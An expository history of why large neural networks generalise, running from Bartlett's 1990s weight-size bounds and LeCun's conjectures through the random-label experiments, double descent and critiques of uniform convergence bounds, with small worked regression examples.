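The statistician Leo Breiman posed several questions to theorists in 1995, after refereeing papers for NIPS, the main conference on neural networks. One was why networks with so many parameters do not overfit.

A year later, Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...* gave part of an answer. He observed that networks often succeed with far fewer training examples than weights, so the VC bounds "seem loose". He proved a bound that depends on the size of the weights and hardly at all on their number.

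His argument uses information that the VC bound ignores. A network that separates two classes computes a number and takes its sign, so that a positive output means one class and a negative output the other. Training usually pushes the output towards +1 or −1, so a well-trained network classifies most of its training examples correctly with room to spare. Bartlett counted an example as clearly correct only if the output had the right sign and was at least some distance γ from zero. Leaving out logarithms, his bound is:

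true error ≤ share of training examples not clearly correct + c × √(D/m)

Here m is the number of training examples, c is a constant, and D is the fat-shattering dimension. It is like the VC dimension, except that the network must produce every labelling of the points with outputs that clear a dividing line by a distance proportional to γ. When a network has small weights, a small change in the input cannot change the output much, so the network can produce every labelling by that distance for only a limited number of points.

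Let A be the largest sum of the sizes of the weights entering any one unit. For a network with n inputs and one hidden layer, if we keep γ and the range of the inputs fixed, the added term grows roughly like

A³ × √(log n / m)

The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, so a network can grow from 100 hidden units to 10,000 without changing it, provided that the total weight entering each unit stays within A. But doubling A multiplies the added term by eight, and it takes 64 times as many examples to undo that.

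The theorem was consistent with the classical bounds. Theorists had shown that the VC bound is nearly the best possible for a method that uses only the number of training examples a network gets wrong. Bartlett improved on it by also using how far the outputs were from zero.

His bound was still too loose to predict an error rate. With A set to 10, the remaining constants set to 1, and 360 inputs, as in Martin and Pittman's images, the added term falls below 100% only after about 5.9 million examples. The theorem also applies only if training ends with small weights and clearly correct outputs, which it doesn't guarantee. But it identified something other than network size that designers could try to control. It supported weight decay and early stopping, which both keep weights small, and gave no reason to remove hidden units. Around the same time, Kowalczyk and Ferra's *MLP Can Provably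 Generalize Much Better than VC-bounds Indicate* showed that for a particular class of input distributions, even the worst-case error of some networks is far below the VC bound.

In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun and colleagues (1998) offered a conjecture about why training would end with small weights even when it isn't designed to produce them. They had trained networks on the 60,000 MNIST digits and tested them on 10,000 others. A network with 300 hidden units misread 4.7% of the test digits, and one with 1,000 hidden units misread 4.5%. The larger network had about 795,000 weights, or 13 for each training image. LeCun and colleagues found it "somewhat of a mystery" that networks with so many free parameters did reasonably well.

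LeCun and colleagues suspected that gradient descent has a "self-regularization" effect. Training starts from small weights, which shrink further in the first few passes through the data. A unit's output follows an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near the middle, so a unit with small weights acts almost like a linear function. A stack of linear functions is itself a linear function, so the network begins with little more capacity than a single layer. As the weights grow, the units become less linear and the effective capacity rises. LeCun and colleagues compared this with Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, in which the learner moves through larger and larger sets of functions, and thought gradient descent did almost the same thing by accident. Researchers now call this kind of effect implicit regularisation.

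LeNet-5 was one of their convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Its test error did not rise with longer training. Their second suggestion was that fairly large training steps kept the weights bouncing around, so the weights could not settle into a narrow dip in the training error and favoured broad ones, where small changes to the weights change the error less.

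LeCun and colleagues called for more evidence, and Caruana and colleagues provided some in 2000. They trained networks with 10 to 400 hidden units on NETtalk and saved each one at the point in training where it performed best on a large test set. Then they trained a network with 800 hidden units and, after every pass through the data, measured how much its predictions differed from those of each saved network. Its predictions were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one, and so on up in size. Stopping its training early therefore gave roughly the model that a smaller network would have learned. However, someone with only a few hundred examples would not have such a large test set.

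None of this was evidence for very large networks. In the MNIST comparison, more than tripling the number of weights reduced the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 0.1. When LeCun and colleagues added artificially distorted digits to the training set, the larger network did slightly worse than the smaller one. LeNet-4, a convolutional network with only about 17,000 weights, misread just 1.1% of digits. A reader in 1998 could reasonably have concluded that good design matters most and that extra weights waste computing time.

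### Why researchers left neural networks

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to make backpropagation widely known in 1986, later blamed practical limits for its decline. He said that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small for the method to work well, and that people started deep networks with weights that were too small. Backpropagation passes corrections back from the output layer by layer, and very small weights made the corrections fade before they reached the early layers. He thought the popular explanation at the time, that backpropagation could not make good use of many layers, was largely wrong.

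Hinton also granted that SVMs were easier to use, gave more repeatable results and had stronger theory behind them. He thought them a sensible choice for typical problems in statistics, where the data have few dimensions, a lot of noise and fairly simple structure. Images and speech have richer structure, and the main difficulty is finding a good way to represent it.

The error rates of the time make the switch to SVMs look reasonable. In his NIPS talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun (2007) listed the best results on MNIST. An SVM misread 1.4% of the digits, and an ordinary network with 800 hidden units misread 1.6%. Someone who wanted a general-purpose classifier lost no accuracy by choosing the SVM and avoided much trial and error. Convolutional networks did better, at 0.8% or less, but they had a reputation for being hard to use. On one slide, LeCun rejected the idea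 that "only Yann can do it" and pointed to a programmer who had put such a network online.

Beyond performance and convenience, part of the SVM's appeal was that its training problem is convex, so every path downhill leads to the same lowest value. Nobody could prove that gradient descent would reach a good solution on a neural network's uneven error surface. Lawrence and colleagues quote Breiman, who was surprised in 1994 that "almost none of the neural net people seem to worry" about this.

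LeCun told his audience that they suffered from an epidemic of "convexivitis". He complained that new models got credit for being convex even if convexity made them unsuitable for the task. He pointed out that researchers in speech and handwriting recognition had long used non-convex models because they worked better. These researchers had much the same computers as everyone else, which suggests that slow hardware was not the only reason networks lost ground. LeCun had his own method to defend. But Breiman, a statistician with no such stake, had also noticed in 1995 that NIPS papers put more and more emphasis on mathematical theory, which he did not think was critical to progress.

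Generalisation bounds seem to have played a smaller and less direct part. SVMs could have far more weights than examples, so people who moved to them were not following the advice to keep the number of weights small. But the bounds gave SVMs prestige. LeCun described an attitude he called "denial", which held that nobody needed anything else because kernel machines can approximate any function and VC bounds guarantee that they generalise. Both premises are true in a sense, but they leave out how large the machine must be to approximate a given function and how many examples it takes to generalise.

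The advice to keep networks small may also have made them look worse than they were. According to LeCun, gradient descent is least reliable when a network has "just the right size to learn the problem". He recommended making the network much larger than necessary and then regularising it, which he said people had learned from SVMs. The teacher-student experiments support this. Someone who followed the advice to keep networks small would have trained networks of about the minimum size, got different results from run to run, and blamed backpropagation. How often this happened is unknown.

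The evidence on these causes consists mostly of recollections and complaints by people who took part. The practical limits Hinton described explain well why networks did not achieve more in the 1990s, but they explain less well why so few machine learning researchers kept working on them. The preference for convex problems and guarantees was probably part of the reason. If so, theory contributed to the decline mainly by shaping what researchers found respectable, and only a little through the prediction that large networks would overfit.

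LeCun's conclusion that "the theory is wrong" when it disagrees with evidence is too strong for the results described here. Lawrence and colleagues had put it better ten years earlier when they wrote that their experiments did not contradict learning theory. The theory did not account for limited training time or for a training method that stops short of the best solution.

### The theoretical case for deep networks

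Theory could also support neural networks. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, two of their remaining advocates, Bengio and LeCun (2007), argued for deep networks, which have many layers. They used the term "shallow" for machines that compute a weighted sum of one layer of fixed or simple features, such as SVMs. As they noted, it was already known that shallow machines can approximate any function. But the theorems don't specify how many features are needed, and some functions need an enormous number.

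The simplest case is parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd. For 32 bits, a circuit can combine the first two bits, combine the result with the third, and so on, using 31 simple gates. If the circuit has only two layers, with AND gates feeding a single OR gate, each AND gate can recognise only one string. The circuit then needs an AND gate for every string with an odd number of 1s, or about 2.1 billion. Bengio and LeCun cited Johan Håstad's proof that, for any number of layers k, some functions that a small circuit can compute with k + 1 layers require a circuit of exponential size with only k layers.

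They made a similar argument about images. An SVM with the most common type of kernel compares a new image with stored training images, pixel by pixel. A capital U shares more pixels with a capital O in the same place than with a copy of itself shifted slightly to one side, so the SVM rates the U as more similar to the O. Storing examples of U in every position, size, slant and style would fix this, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of ways a letter can vary. A deep network can instead detect strokes in its first layers and combine them into letters in later ones, reusing the same stroke detectors many times.

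The argument has gaps. The parity result holds for circuits of AND and OR gates, and Bengio and LeCun themselves described a compact circuit of threshold units that computes parity in only three layers. Håstad's theorem shows that some functions need depth, but it doesn't show that recognising objects is one of them. Even when a small deep network exists, gradient descent may not find it.

But they also had measurements. LeCun's 2007 talk included a test with 291,600 training images of objects he had shifted and placed on cluttered backgrounds. An SVM misclassified 43.3% of new images, and a convolutional network misclassified 7.8%. When LeCun replaced the trained network's last layer with an SVM, the error fell to 5.9%. The SVM worked well on features the network had learned, so its weakness was its fixed way of comparing pixels.

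Bengio and LeCun also made unusual use of the no-free-lunch theorem, arguing that since no method can learn everything, researchers should look for methods suited to the tasks that animals and people can do, such as seeing, hearing, planning and using language. They listed what such a method would need, including many layers, millions of adjustable parameters and the ability to train on very large data sets. LeCun predicted in his talk that vision, speech and language would ultimately require deep systems.

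That forecast turned out well, but they were less accurate about the method. Both expected a lot from training a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data before showing it any labels, whereas the network that convinced most of the field learned only from labelled images.

### ImageNet

That network came from Hinton's group in Toronto. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a convolutional network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, using 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its top-ranked class was wrong for 39.7% of the test photographs, and the right class was missing from its top five for 18.9%. Both error rates were considerably lower than the previous best. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a version of the network had a top-five error rate of 15.3%, against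 26.2% for the runner-up.

The network had 60 million parameters, or about 46 for each training photograph. Even with a tolerated error of 39.7%, the examples-per-weight rule requires about 151 million photographs, 116 times as many as Krizhevsky and colleagues had. But they used a new regularisation method to reduce overfitting in the last layers, which held most of the parameters, so their success does not show that a network of this size can do without capacity control.

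The result fits Hinton's explanation of the decline. The network was similar to the ones LeCun had built in the 1990s, but larger, and it was still trained with backpropagation. The biggest change was scale. ImageNet had more than 130 times as many training images as the postal data Vapnik had used in the early 1990s, which had 9,709, and graphics processors made it possible to train on ImageNet within days. No new generalisation bound had given researchers a reason to expect success.

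Vapnik's criticism in 2015 centred on this lack of theory. He compared deep learning with brute force and, according to KDnuggets, said that it was not science and distracted from machine learning's real purpose of understanding mechanisms. He likened studying learning to building a Stradivarius, and solving practical problems to playing the violin. A violinist can make beautiful music without formally understanding how it comes about. He and Nathan Intrator of Tel Aviv University also said that a baby does not need billions of labelled examples to learn. The Toronto network had needed about 1,300 labelled photographs per class.

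## 2014 to 2020: experiments that broke the link between size and overfitting

Krizhevsky and colleagues had regularised their ImageNet network, and Caruana and colleagues had relied on early stopping, so defenders of the old advice could still credit those protections for large networks' success. From 2014, researchers tested this explanation by removing them.

### Adding hidden units after the fit is perfect

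For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, which fall into ten classes. They shrank the images to 100 pixels and used 50,000 digits and 40,000 photographs for training. They added no weight decay and kept training until the training error reached zero, if the network was large enough to get there.

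On MNIST, a network with 32 hidden units and 3,520 weights fit the training data perfectly. Test error kept falling in larger networks, and it did not rise even when weights outnumbered training images, which happens at about 455 units. The classical view predicted a rise, because extra units add capacity but cannot improve a fit that is already perfect.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether the larger networks did better because they could represent a better rule. They trained a network with only four hidden units on the digits and changed every label to that network's answer, so any network with at least four hidden units could represent the right rule exactly. They then trained new networks on 2,000 of the relabelled digits. The test error still fell as the networks grew past the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. The same thing happened when they replaced 5% of the labels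 with random ones.

Neyshabur and colleagues, like LeCun and colleagues in 1998, suspected implicit regularisation. In a large network, most settings of the weights that fit the training data perfectly would do badly on new data, yet training seems to avoid them. A larger network may also have simpler perfect fits, such as ones with smaller weights overall. Neyshabur and colleagues said they did not know which notion of simplicity was at work. It was also unclear how much the choice of training method mattered, because their results hardly changed when they switched to conjugate gradient, the method that had made overfitting much worse in one of Caruana's experiments.

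The experiment is strong evidence that the number of weights is not what controls overfitting, at least for small networks on easy images. It does not conflict with the VC bound, which is only an upper limit.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave networks a task on which generalisation is impossible. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images) and ImageNet (1.3 million) with a random one, then trained the networks as before, with the same step sizes. The networks included two versions of Inception, a convolutional design from Google, and a small version of Krizhevsky and colleagues' AlexNet.

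| Network and data | Test accuracy, regularised | Test accuracy, not regularised | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 77.8% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

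The random-label results in the table come from networks without regularisation. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so these results mean the networks memorised the labels and learned nothing else. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels.

The small Inception network reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 with both true and random labels. Its error on new photographs was about 14% with true labels and 90% with random ones. The architecture, the number of weights (1.6 million), the VC dimension, the images and the training method were the same in both runs. Any measure that depends only on the class of functions the network can represent therefore has the same value in both. A bound built on such a measure has to allow for the 90-point gap between training and test error that random labels produce, so even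 with true labels it guarantees no better accuracy than guessing.

The argument applies to the VC dimension and to Rademacher complexity, a later measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels on a given set of inputs. Zhang and colleagues extended the argument to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of training in the worst case. Uniform stability depends on the training method but not on how the labels relate to the images, so it cannot distinguish the two runs either.

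They also tried labels that were only partly random. The networks fitted every mixture perfectly, and the test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased. So a network could memorise the wrong labels and still learn from the right ones. A classical statistician would have expected a perfect fit to noisy labels to ruin the predictions.

A short theorem in the paper shows how small a network can be and still memorise its training data. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs for n training examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

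Regularisation still helped. Removing all of it on ImageNet lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, mostly through the loss of data augmentation, which adds cropped and otherwise altered copies of the training images. With augmentation alone, the network reached 73.0%. A network trained on ImageNet with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, still fitted 91% of the random labels. But the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when Zhang and colleagues turned weight decay on. The argument against capacity measures does not apply to that case, because weight decay may have confined the network to a class too small to memorise the labels.

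These experiments don't disprove any theorem of learning theory. The VC bound still holds, but Zhang and colleagues showed that successful networks have too much capacity for the bound to explain their success.

### The double descent curve

Many careful researchers had seen overfitting, yet networks seemed able to grow past a perfect fit without harm. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that both observations were right for different ranges of model size. The ranges meet at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit all its training data. As model size increases, test error first follows the textbook U-shaped curve, peaks at the threshold, and then falls again, often below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

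The clearest experiment in "Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off" (2019) used a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights were random and fixed. Training set only the output weights, so the problem reduced to linear regression on random features of the image. With 10,000 training images of handwritten digits, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was no better than guessing. With many more features, it beat the best small model.

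Fully trained networks gave a similar curve. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs for each, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, because results from random starts varied a lot. When they used random starts throughout, the curve was noisier but kept its shape.

"Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off" (2019) gives several reasons why people had missed the second descent in test error. The peak before it is narrow, so someone who tries only a few model sizes may skip it. Early stopping and other regularisation flatten the peak. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features and had no reason to go past the interpolation threshold, where a model can fit its training data exactly.

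### Why the error peaks, in a small regression

A regression with two training examples shows the mechanism. Suppose the right answer always equals the first feature, so the right weights are 1 for that feature and 0 for the rest. In the first example, the features are 1 and 0 and the recorded answer is 1. In the second, the features are 1 and 0.1, and the recorded answer is 1.1 because a measurement error added 0.1. If the features in new data are independent, with an average of 0 and an average square of 1, then the expected squared error on that data, leaving aside noise in the answers, is the squared distance between the learned weights and the right ones.

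A model that uses only the first feature cannot fit both answers. Least squares gives it a weight of 1.05, and its expected error is 0.0025.

A model with both features has as many parameters as examples, and exactly one setting fits the data, with a weight of 1 on each feature. The recorded answers differ by 0.1, and only the second feature, which also differs by 0.1, can account for that difference. A measurement error of 0.1 therefore becomes an error of 1 in the second weight, and the expected error is 1, which is 400 times as large as before.

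With a third feature that is irrelevant but happens to be 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. One is the previous solution with a zero for the new feature, whose squared weights add up to 2. The minimum-norm solution is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Its weights are about 1.047, 0.055 and −0.047, and their squares add up to 1.10. Its expected error is 0.0075, close to that of the one-feature model, even though it reproduces the faulty measurement exactly.

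An extra feature can never raise the smallest sum of squares, because the old solution remains available, but it can raise the error. If the third feature had been 1 in both examples, it would not have helped to tell them apart, and the expected error would have risen to 1.5. A single extra feature can easily fail to distinguish the examples, but many independent ones rarely all fail.

The training method matters because it determines which perfect fit the model reaches. As Nakkiran (2019) explains in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gradient descent starting from zero weights ends at the minimum-norm solution. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights move only in directions the examples cover.

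Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the whole curve for a regression with random data. Let n be the number of examples and p the number of features the model uses. Call the sum of squared true weights on those features the used signal, and the sum on the remaining features the missed signal. If p is at most n − 2, then

expected error = (missed signal + noise) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

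If p is at least n + 2, then

expected error = used signal × (1 − n/p) + (missed signal + noise) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1))

One of their cases has 40 examples, 100 features to choose from at random, a total signal of 1 and a noise of 0.04. The formulas give these errors, which include the noise in new answers:

| Features used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
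| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

When the number of features p is near the number of examples, n = 40, the denominators n − p − 1 and p − n − 1 are close to zero, so the model greatly magnifies noise and missed signal. The magnification fades as p moves away from 40 in either direction. Above 40 features, the minimum-norm solution also loses a share 1 − n/p of the signal in the features it uses, because 40 examples cover only 40 of the p directions. With all 100 features, this loss accounts for 0.60 of the total error of 0.67.

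The case also shows when a larger model does not help. The features are all about equally weak, and they are added without regard to importance. Belkin, Hsu and Xu found that if an analyst knows which features matter most and adds those first, error is lowest with 40 features or fewer, as classical statistics would predict.

When the number of features is fixed, the peak appears as the number of examples grows. For 1,000 features, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, Nakkiran's approximation gives an avoidable error of 0.19 with 900 examples and 1.00 with 990. Over this range, more data makes the model worse because it brings the number of examples closer to the number of features.

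Belkin, Hsu and Xu cite a proof by Hastie and colleagues that the best amount of ridge regularisation, the equivalent of weight decay, removes double descent in regression. The peak can also occur where the numbers of parameters and training examples differ. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) gives cases in which it occurs while the model still has fewer parameters than training examples.

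### Earlier sightings in physics and statistics

Double descent had been in print for three decades when Belkin and colleagues discussed its "historical absence". *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traced it to an experiment by Vallet and others in 1989, the same year as Baum and Haussler's paper. Vallet's group trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and saw the error peak as the number of examples grew. They also found that regularisation helped.

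Physicists who studied learning often plotted error against the ratio of examples to parameters. In 1990 Manfred Opper and other physicists gave a first theoretical account of the curve's shape. They proved that, in certain settings with very many parameters, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as this ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. Robert Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000.

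In Duin's experiments, the linear SVM improved steadily without a peak, and the physicists' calculations gave the same result for a closely related method. Researchers who switched from neural networks to SVMs in the 1990s may therefore have had little chance to see the peak.

The early work concerned simple linear models, and Loog and colleagues acknowledged that Belkin's group went well beyond it by showing the effect in two-layer networks and random forests. But physicists had already proved by 1990 that error need not keep rising as parameters outnumber examples. They published the proof in journals that few people who designed networks had reason to read.

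### Double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in modern networks. They varied the width of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They did the same with transformers, the design behind today's language models, trained on translation. They trained each network for a long, fixed time.

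The peak was strongest when they deliberately mislabelled some of the data. With clean labels, the error of one family of networks on CIFAR-10 only levelled off near the threshold. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, there was a peak even without added noise. Their explanation is similar to the one for the two-feature regression. A network that can only just fit the data has in effect one way to do so, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels spoils the rest of what it has learned.

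Training time had a similar effect to size. The test error of a large network trained on noisy labels could fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. For transformers of some sizes, raising the number of training sentences from 4,000 to 18,000 made translation worse, because the larger set moved the threshold up to those sizes.

Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches roughly zero training error. They conjectured that test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples. The VC dimension cannot locate the peak, because wrong labels, data augmentation and longer training all move it without changing the class of functions. But their measure is of limited use for prediction, because finding its value requires training the network, and they had no formula for the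 width of the region around the peak where raising effective model complexity may increase test error.

These experiments partly support the old advice. A larger network can be worse, and anyone who worked near the threshold with noisy labels would have seen it. The mistake was to assume that test error keeps rising as networks grow past the threshold. Early stopping removed the peak in most of the settings tested, which fits the mild overfitting that Caruana and colleagues had observed.

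The peak may hardly matter for the largest models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, with its million images and thousand classes, which would put many ImageNet networks on the classical side of the threshold. That estimate seems too high if fitting only means choosing the right class, since Zhang and colleagues reached 99.5% training accuracy on ImageNet with a far smaller network.

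### Whether the U-shaped curve survives

Double descent contradicts the U-shaped curve only if the number of parameters is the right measure of a model's complexity. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argued that it is the wrong measure for classical methods. They repeated the experiments of Belkin's group on decision trees, boosting and linear regression.

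A decision tree sorts examples into leaves through a series of questions, and it cannot have more leaves than there are training examples. To add parameters beyond that limit, Belkin and colleagues had averaged the predictions of more and more full-sized trees. The horizontal axis of their plot showed the size of one tree up to the threshold and the number of trees beyond it. The second descent began exactly where they switched from one to the other. When Curth and colleagues switched at other points, they could move or remove the peak. Larger trees gave an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped curve when the number of trees was fixed, and adding more trees of a fixed size only helped.

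Curth and colleagues found that linear regression can grow in two ways. When a model has more features than its n training examples, the minimum-norm solution is the same as that of a two-step procedure, which first condenses the features into n combinations without using the answers, and then fits n weights to the answers. Adding more features then improves the combinations but does not increase the number of fitted weights.

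They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Each of these methods predicts by taking a weighted sum of the training answers. To calculate the effective number, they squared the weights used for each new input, added up the squares, averaged that total over all the new inputs, and multiplied by the number of training examples. For example, a method that averages the answers of the 10 nearest of 10,000 training examples gives each of those 10 a weight of 0.1. The squared weights add up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for every input, so the effective number is 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000.

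In the two-example regression above, the effective number is 1 with one feature, 402 with two and about 2 with three. The corresponding errors are 0.0025, 1 and 0.0075, so the error rises with the effective number and the second descent disappears. Curth and colleagues found a similar result in all three of their experiments, where the curves became U-shaped again.

Curth and colleagues' case is strongest for trees and boosting, where the original plots joined two different kinds of growth. It does not invalidate the measurements by Belkin's group, and it does not vindicate the examples-per-weight rule, which counted raw weights. The U-shaped curve still holds under a complexity measure that has to be calculated from the fitted model because the model's size does not determine it. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks and called the extension to them a non-trivial question.

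### Bounds that grow with more data

After the random-label experiments, theorists could still save uniform convergence by applying it only to the functions that training finds on real data. Many of the new bounds did this by using the size of the trained weights, as Bartlett had done in the 1990s, or how far they had moved from their initial values.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how uniform convergence bounds change with the number of training examples, m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every example, until the networks classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a wide margin. The test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, while two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error therefore dropped to about 30% of its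 earlier value and the bounds rose more than sixfold.

The bounds divide measures of the network's weights by √m, where m is the number of training examples. Those measures grew faster than √m, so the bounds grew as data were added, whereas the older bounds based on parameter counts shrink. The problem was less severe when Nagarajan and Kolter averaged each update over a larger batch of examples, so it depends on how the network is trained.

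They then built a case in which no bound of this kind can work. Each input has a short signal part, which reveals the class, and a very long noise part, which is random. A linear classifier learns by adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. With 1,000 training examples and 1,024,000 noise coordinates, the signal part of a new input moves the classifier's output by 4 in the right direction and the noise part moves it by about 1 in a random direction, so the classifier is wrong on about 3 new inputs in 100,000.

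For a training example, the noise part adds another 32 in the right direction because the classifier has stored that noise in its weights, so the output is about 36. Reversing the sign of the noise in each training example while keeping the label changes the output to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example in this reversed training set wrong.

The reversed set is as likely to occur as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share δ of unlucky training sets, but it must exclude the same sets for all classifiers. On every remaining set, each classifier that training might produce must have about the same error as on new data. Here the classifier trained on each set gets every example in the reversed set wrong. Avoiding this would mean excluding at least one set from each original and reversed pair, and so at least half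 of all training sets, but the theorem takes δ to be at most a quarter. So even the tightest uniform convergence bound allows an error of nearly 100% for classifiers that are almost never wrong on new data.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. The network's error on new points was small and fell with more training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. Here they measured a trained network, because nobody could derive the outcome of training mathematically.

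Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training examples. The irregularities almost never affect new inputs, yet a uniform bound has to allow for them. This remains a conjecture for networks trained on photographs or text, because the proof, like that of the no-free-lunch theorem, uses a source of data built for the purpose. The proof also covers only training without explicit regularisation, and only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can lie from the true error in either direction. A bound that limited only how far the true error exceeds the training error could escape the result, but Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no standard technique that gives one. They showed that even PAC-Bayes bounds, the family behind Dziugaite and Roy's result for randomised networks, are nearly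 vacuous in their examples.

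## 2017 to 2026: explanations of generalisation, and whether the old theory was wrong or misused

Nagarajan and Kolter showed that uniform convergence can fail to explain why a network generalises. Most other accounts share the idea that a large network can represent many functions that fit its training data, and that training tends to end at a simple one. They differ over what "simple" means and why training ends there.

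Theorists also disagree about whether these accounts are new. If mathematics available in 1995 could explain the success of large networks, people had misused the theory or overlooked parts of it; otherwise, the theory itself was incomplete.

### How training favours simple functions

Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training method to find simple solutions even though nothing in the objective favours them. In linear regression, it leads gradient descent to the minimum-norm solution. A deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, can still represent only linear functions, but the added layers make it learn the parts of a function one after another, strongest first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) credits Andrew Saxe and others with showing this in 2014.

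The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, a and b, so the network multiplies its input by w = ab. If the right multiplier is s and the two weights start out equal, then in suitable units

rate of change of w = 2w(s − w)

The factor w appears because the update to each weight is proportional to the other weight. Starting from 0.001, w reaches half its final value after 3.5 units of time if s is 1, but only after 23 units if s is 0.1. With a single layer, the rate is s − w, and w gets halfway after 0.7 units for both values of s. The second layer therefore makes the network learn strong patterns well before weak ones. Some theorists think this helps generalisation because accidental patterns in the training data tend to be weak. That would fit the finding by Caruana and colleagues that a large network, as it trains, passes through the models that smaller networks learn.

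The size of the training steps matters too. Near the bottom of a dip in the training error, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − η × curvature, where curvature measures how sharply the dip rises. If η is 0.1 and the curvature is 19, the factor is −0.9, so the weights hop from side to side and settle. If the curvature is 21, the factor is −1.1, and each hop is longer than the last. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η. When Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2021, the curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed close to it. This supports what LeCun and colleagues suspected in 1998, that large steps keep the weights out of narrow dips. It is less clear whether this explains good generalisation, and Simon and colleagues list as an open question why lower curvature only sometimes improves performance on new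 data.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, doubts that the details of the training method matter much. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training error. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way. If that holds generally, most settings that fit the data also generalise, and a training method would tend to reach bad ones only if it favoured them. Neyshabur and colleagues had assumed in 2014 that most perfect fits generalise badly and that training avoids them. Random guessing cannot find the weights of a large network, so the experiment cannot settle the matter for networks of practical size.

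### When fitting noise is harmless

Zhang and colleagues had found that networks could memorise wrong labels and still learn from the right ones. Theorists call this benign overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its training data perfectly with little loss of accuracy on new data.

Linear regression can show how this is possible. Suppose there are 100 training examples, and the right answer always equals one strong feature, whose average square is 1. Each recorded answer is the right answer plus random noise with a variance of 1. The model also receives 10,000 irrelevant features, each with an average square of 0.0001.

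The minimum-norm solution reproduces all 100 recorded answers exactly. It gives the strong feature a weight of about 0.99 on average, because that accounts for what the examples have in common with the smallest norm. It fits the noise by spreading small adjustments over the 10,000 weak features. A new example's values for those features are unrelated to the ones in the training set, so the adjustments mostly cancel out. The memorised noise adds only about 0.01 to the expected squared error, or 1% of the noise variance.

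With 110 irrelevant features of the same total strength, the memorised noise would add about 11, because there would be too few features to spread it across. This is the peak of the double descent curve. Overfitting also stops being benign if the irrelevant features are too strong. If each of the 10,000 had an average square of 0.01, the solution would give the strong feature a weight of only about 0.5.

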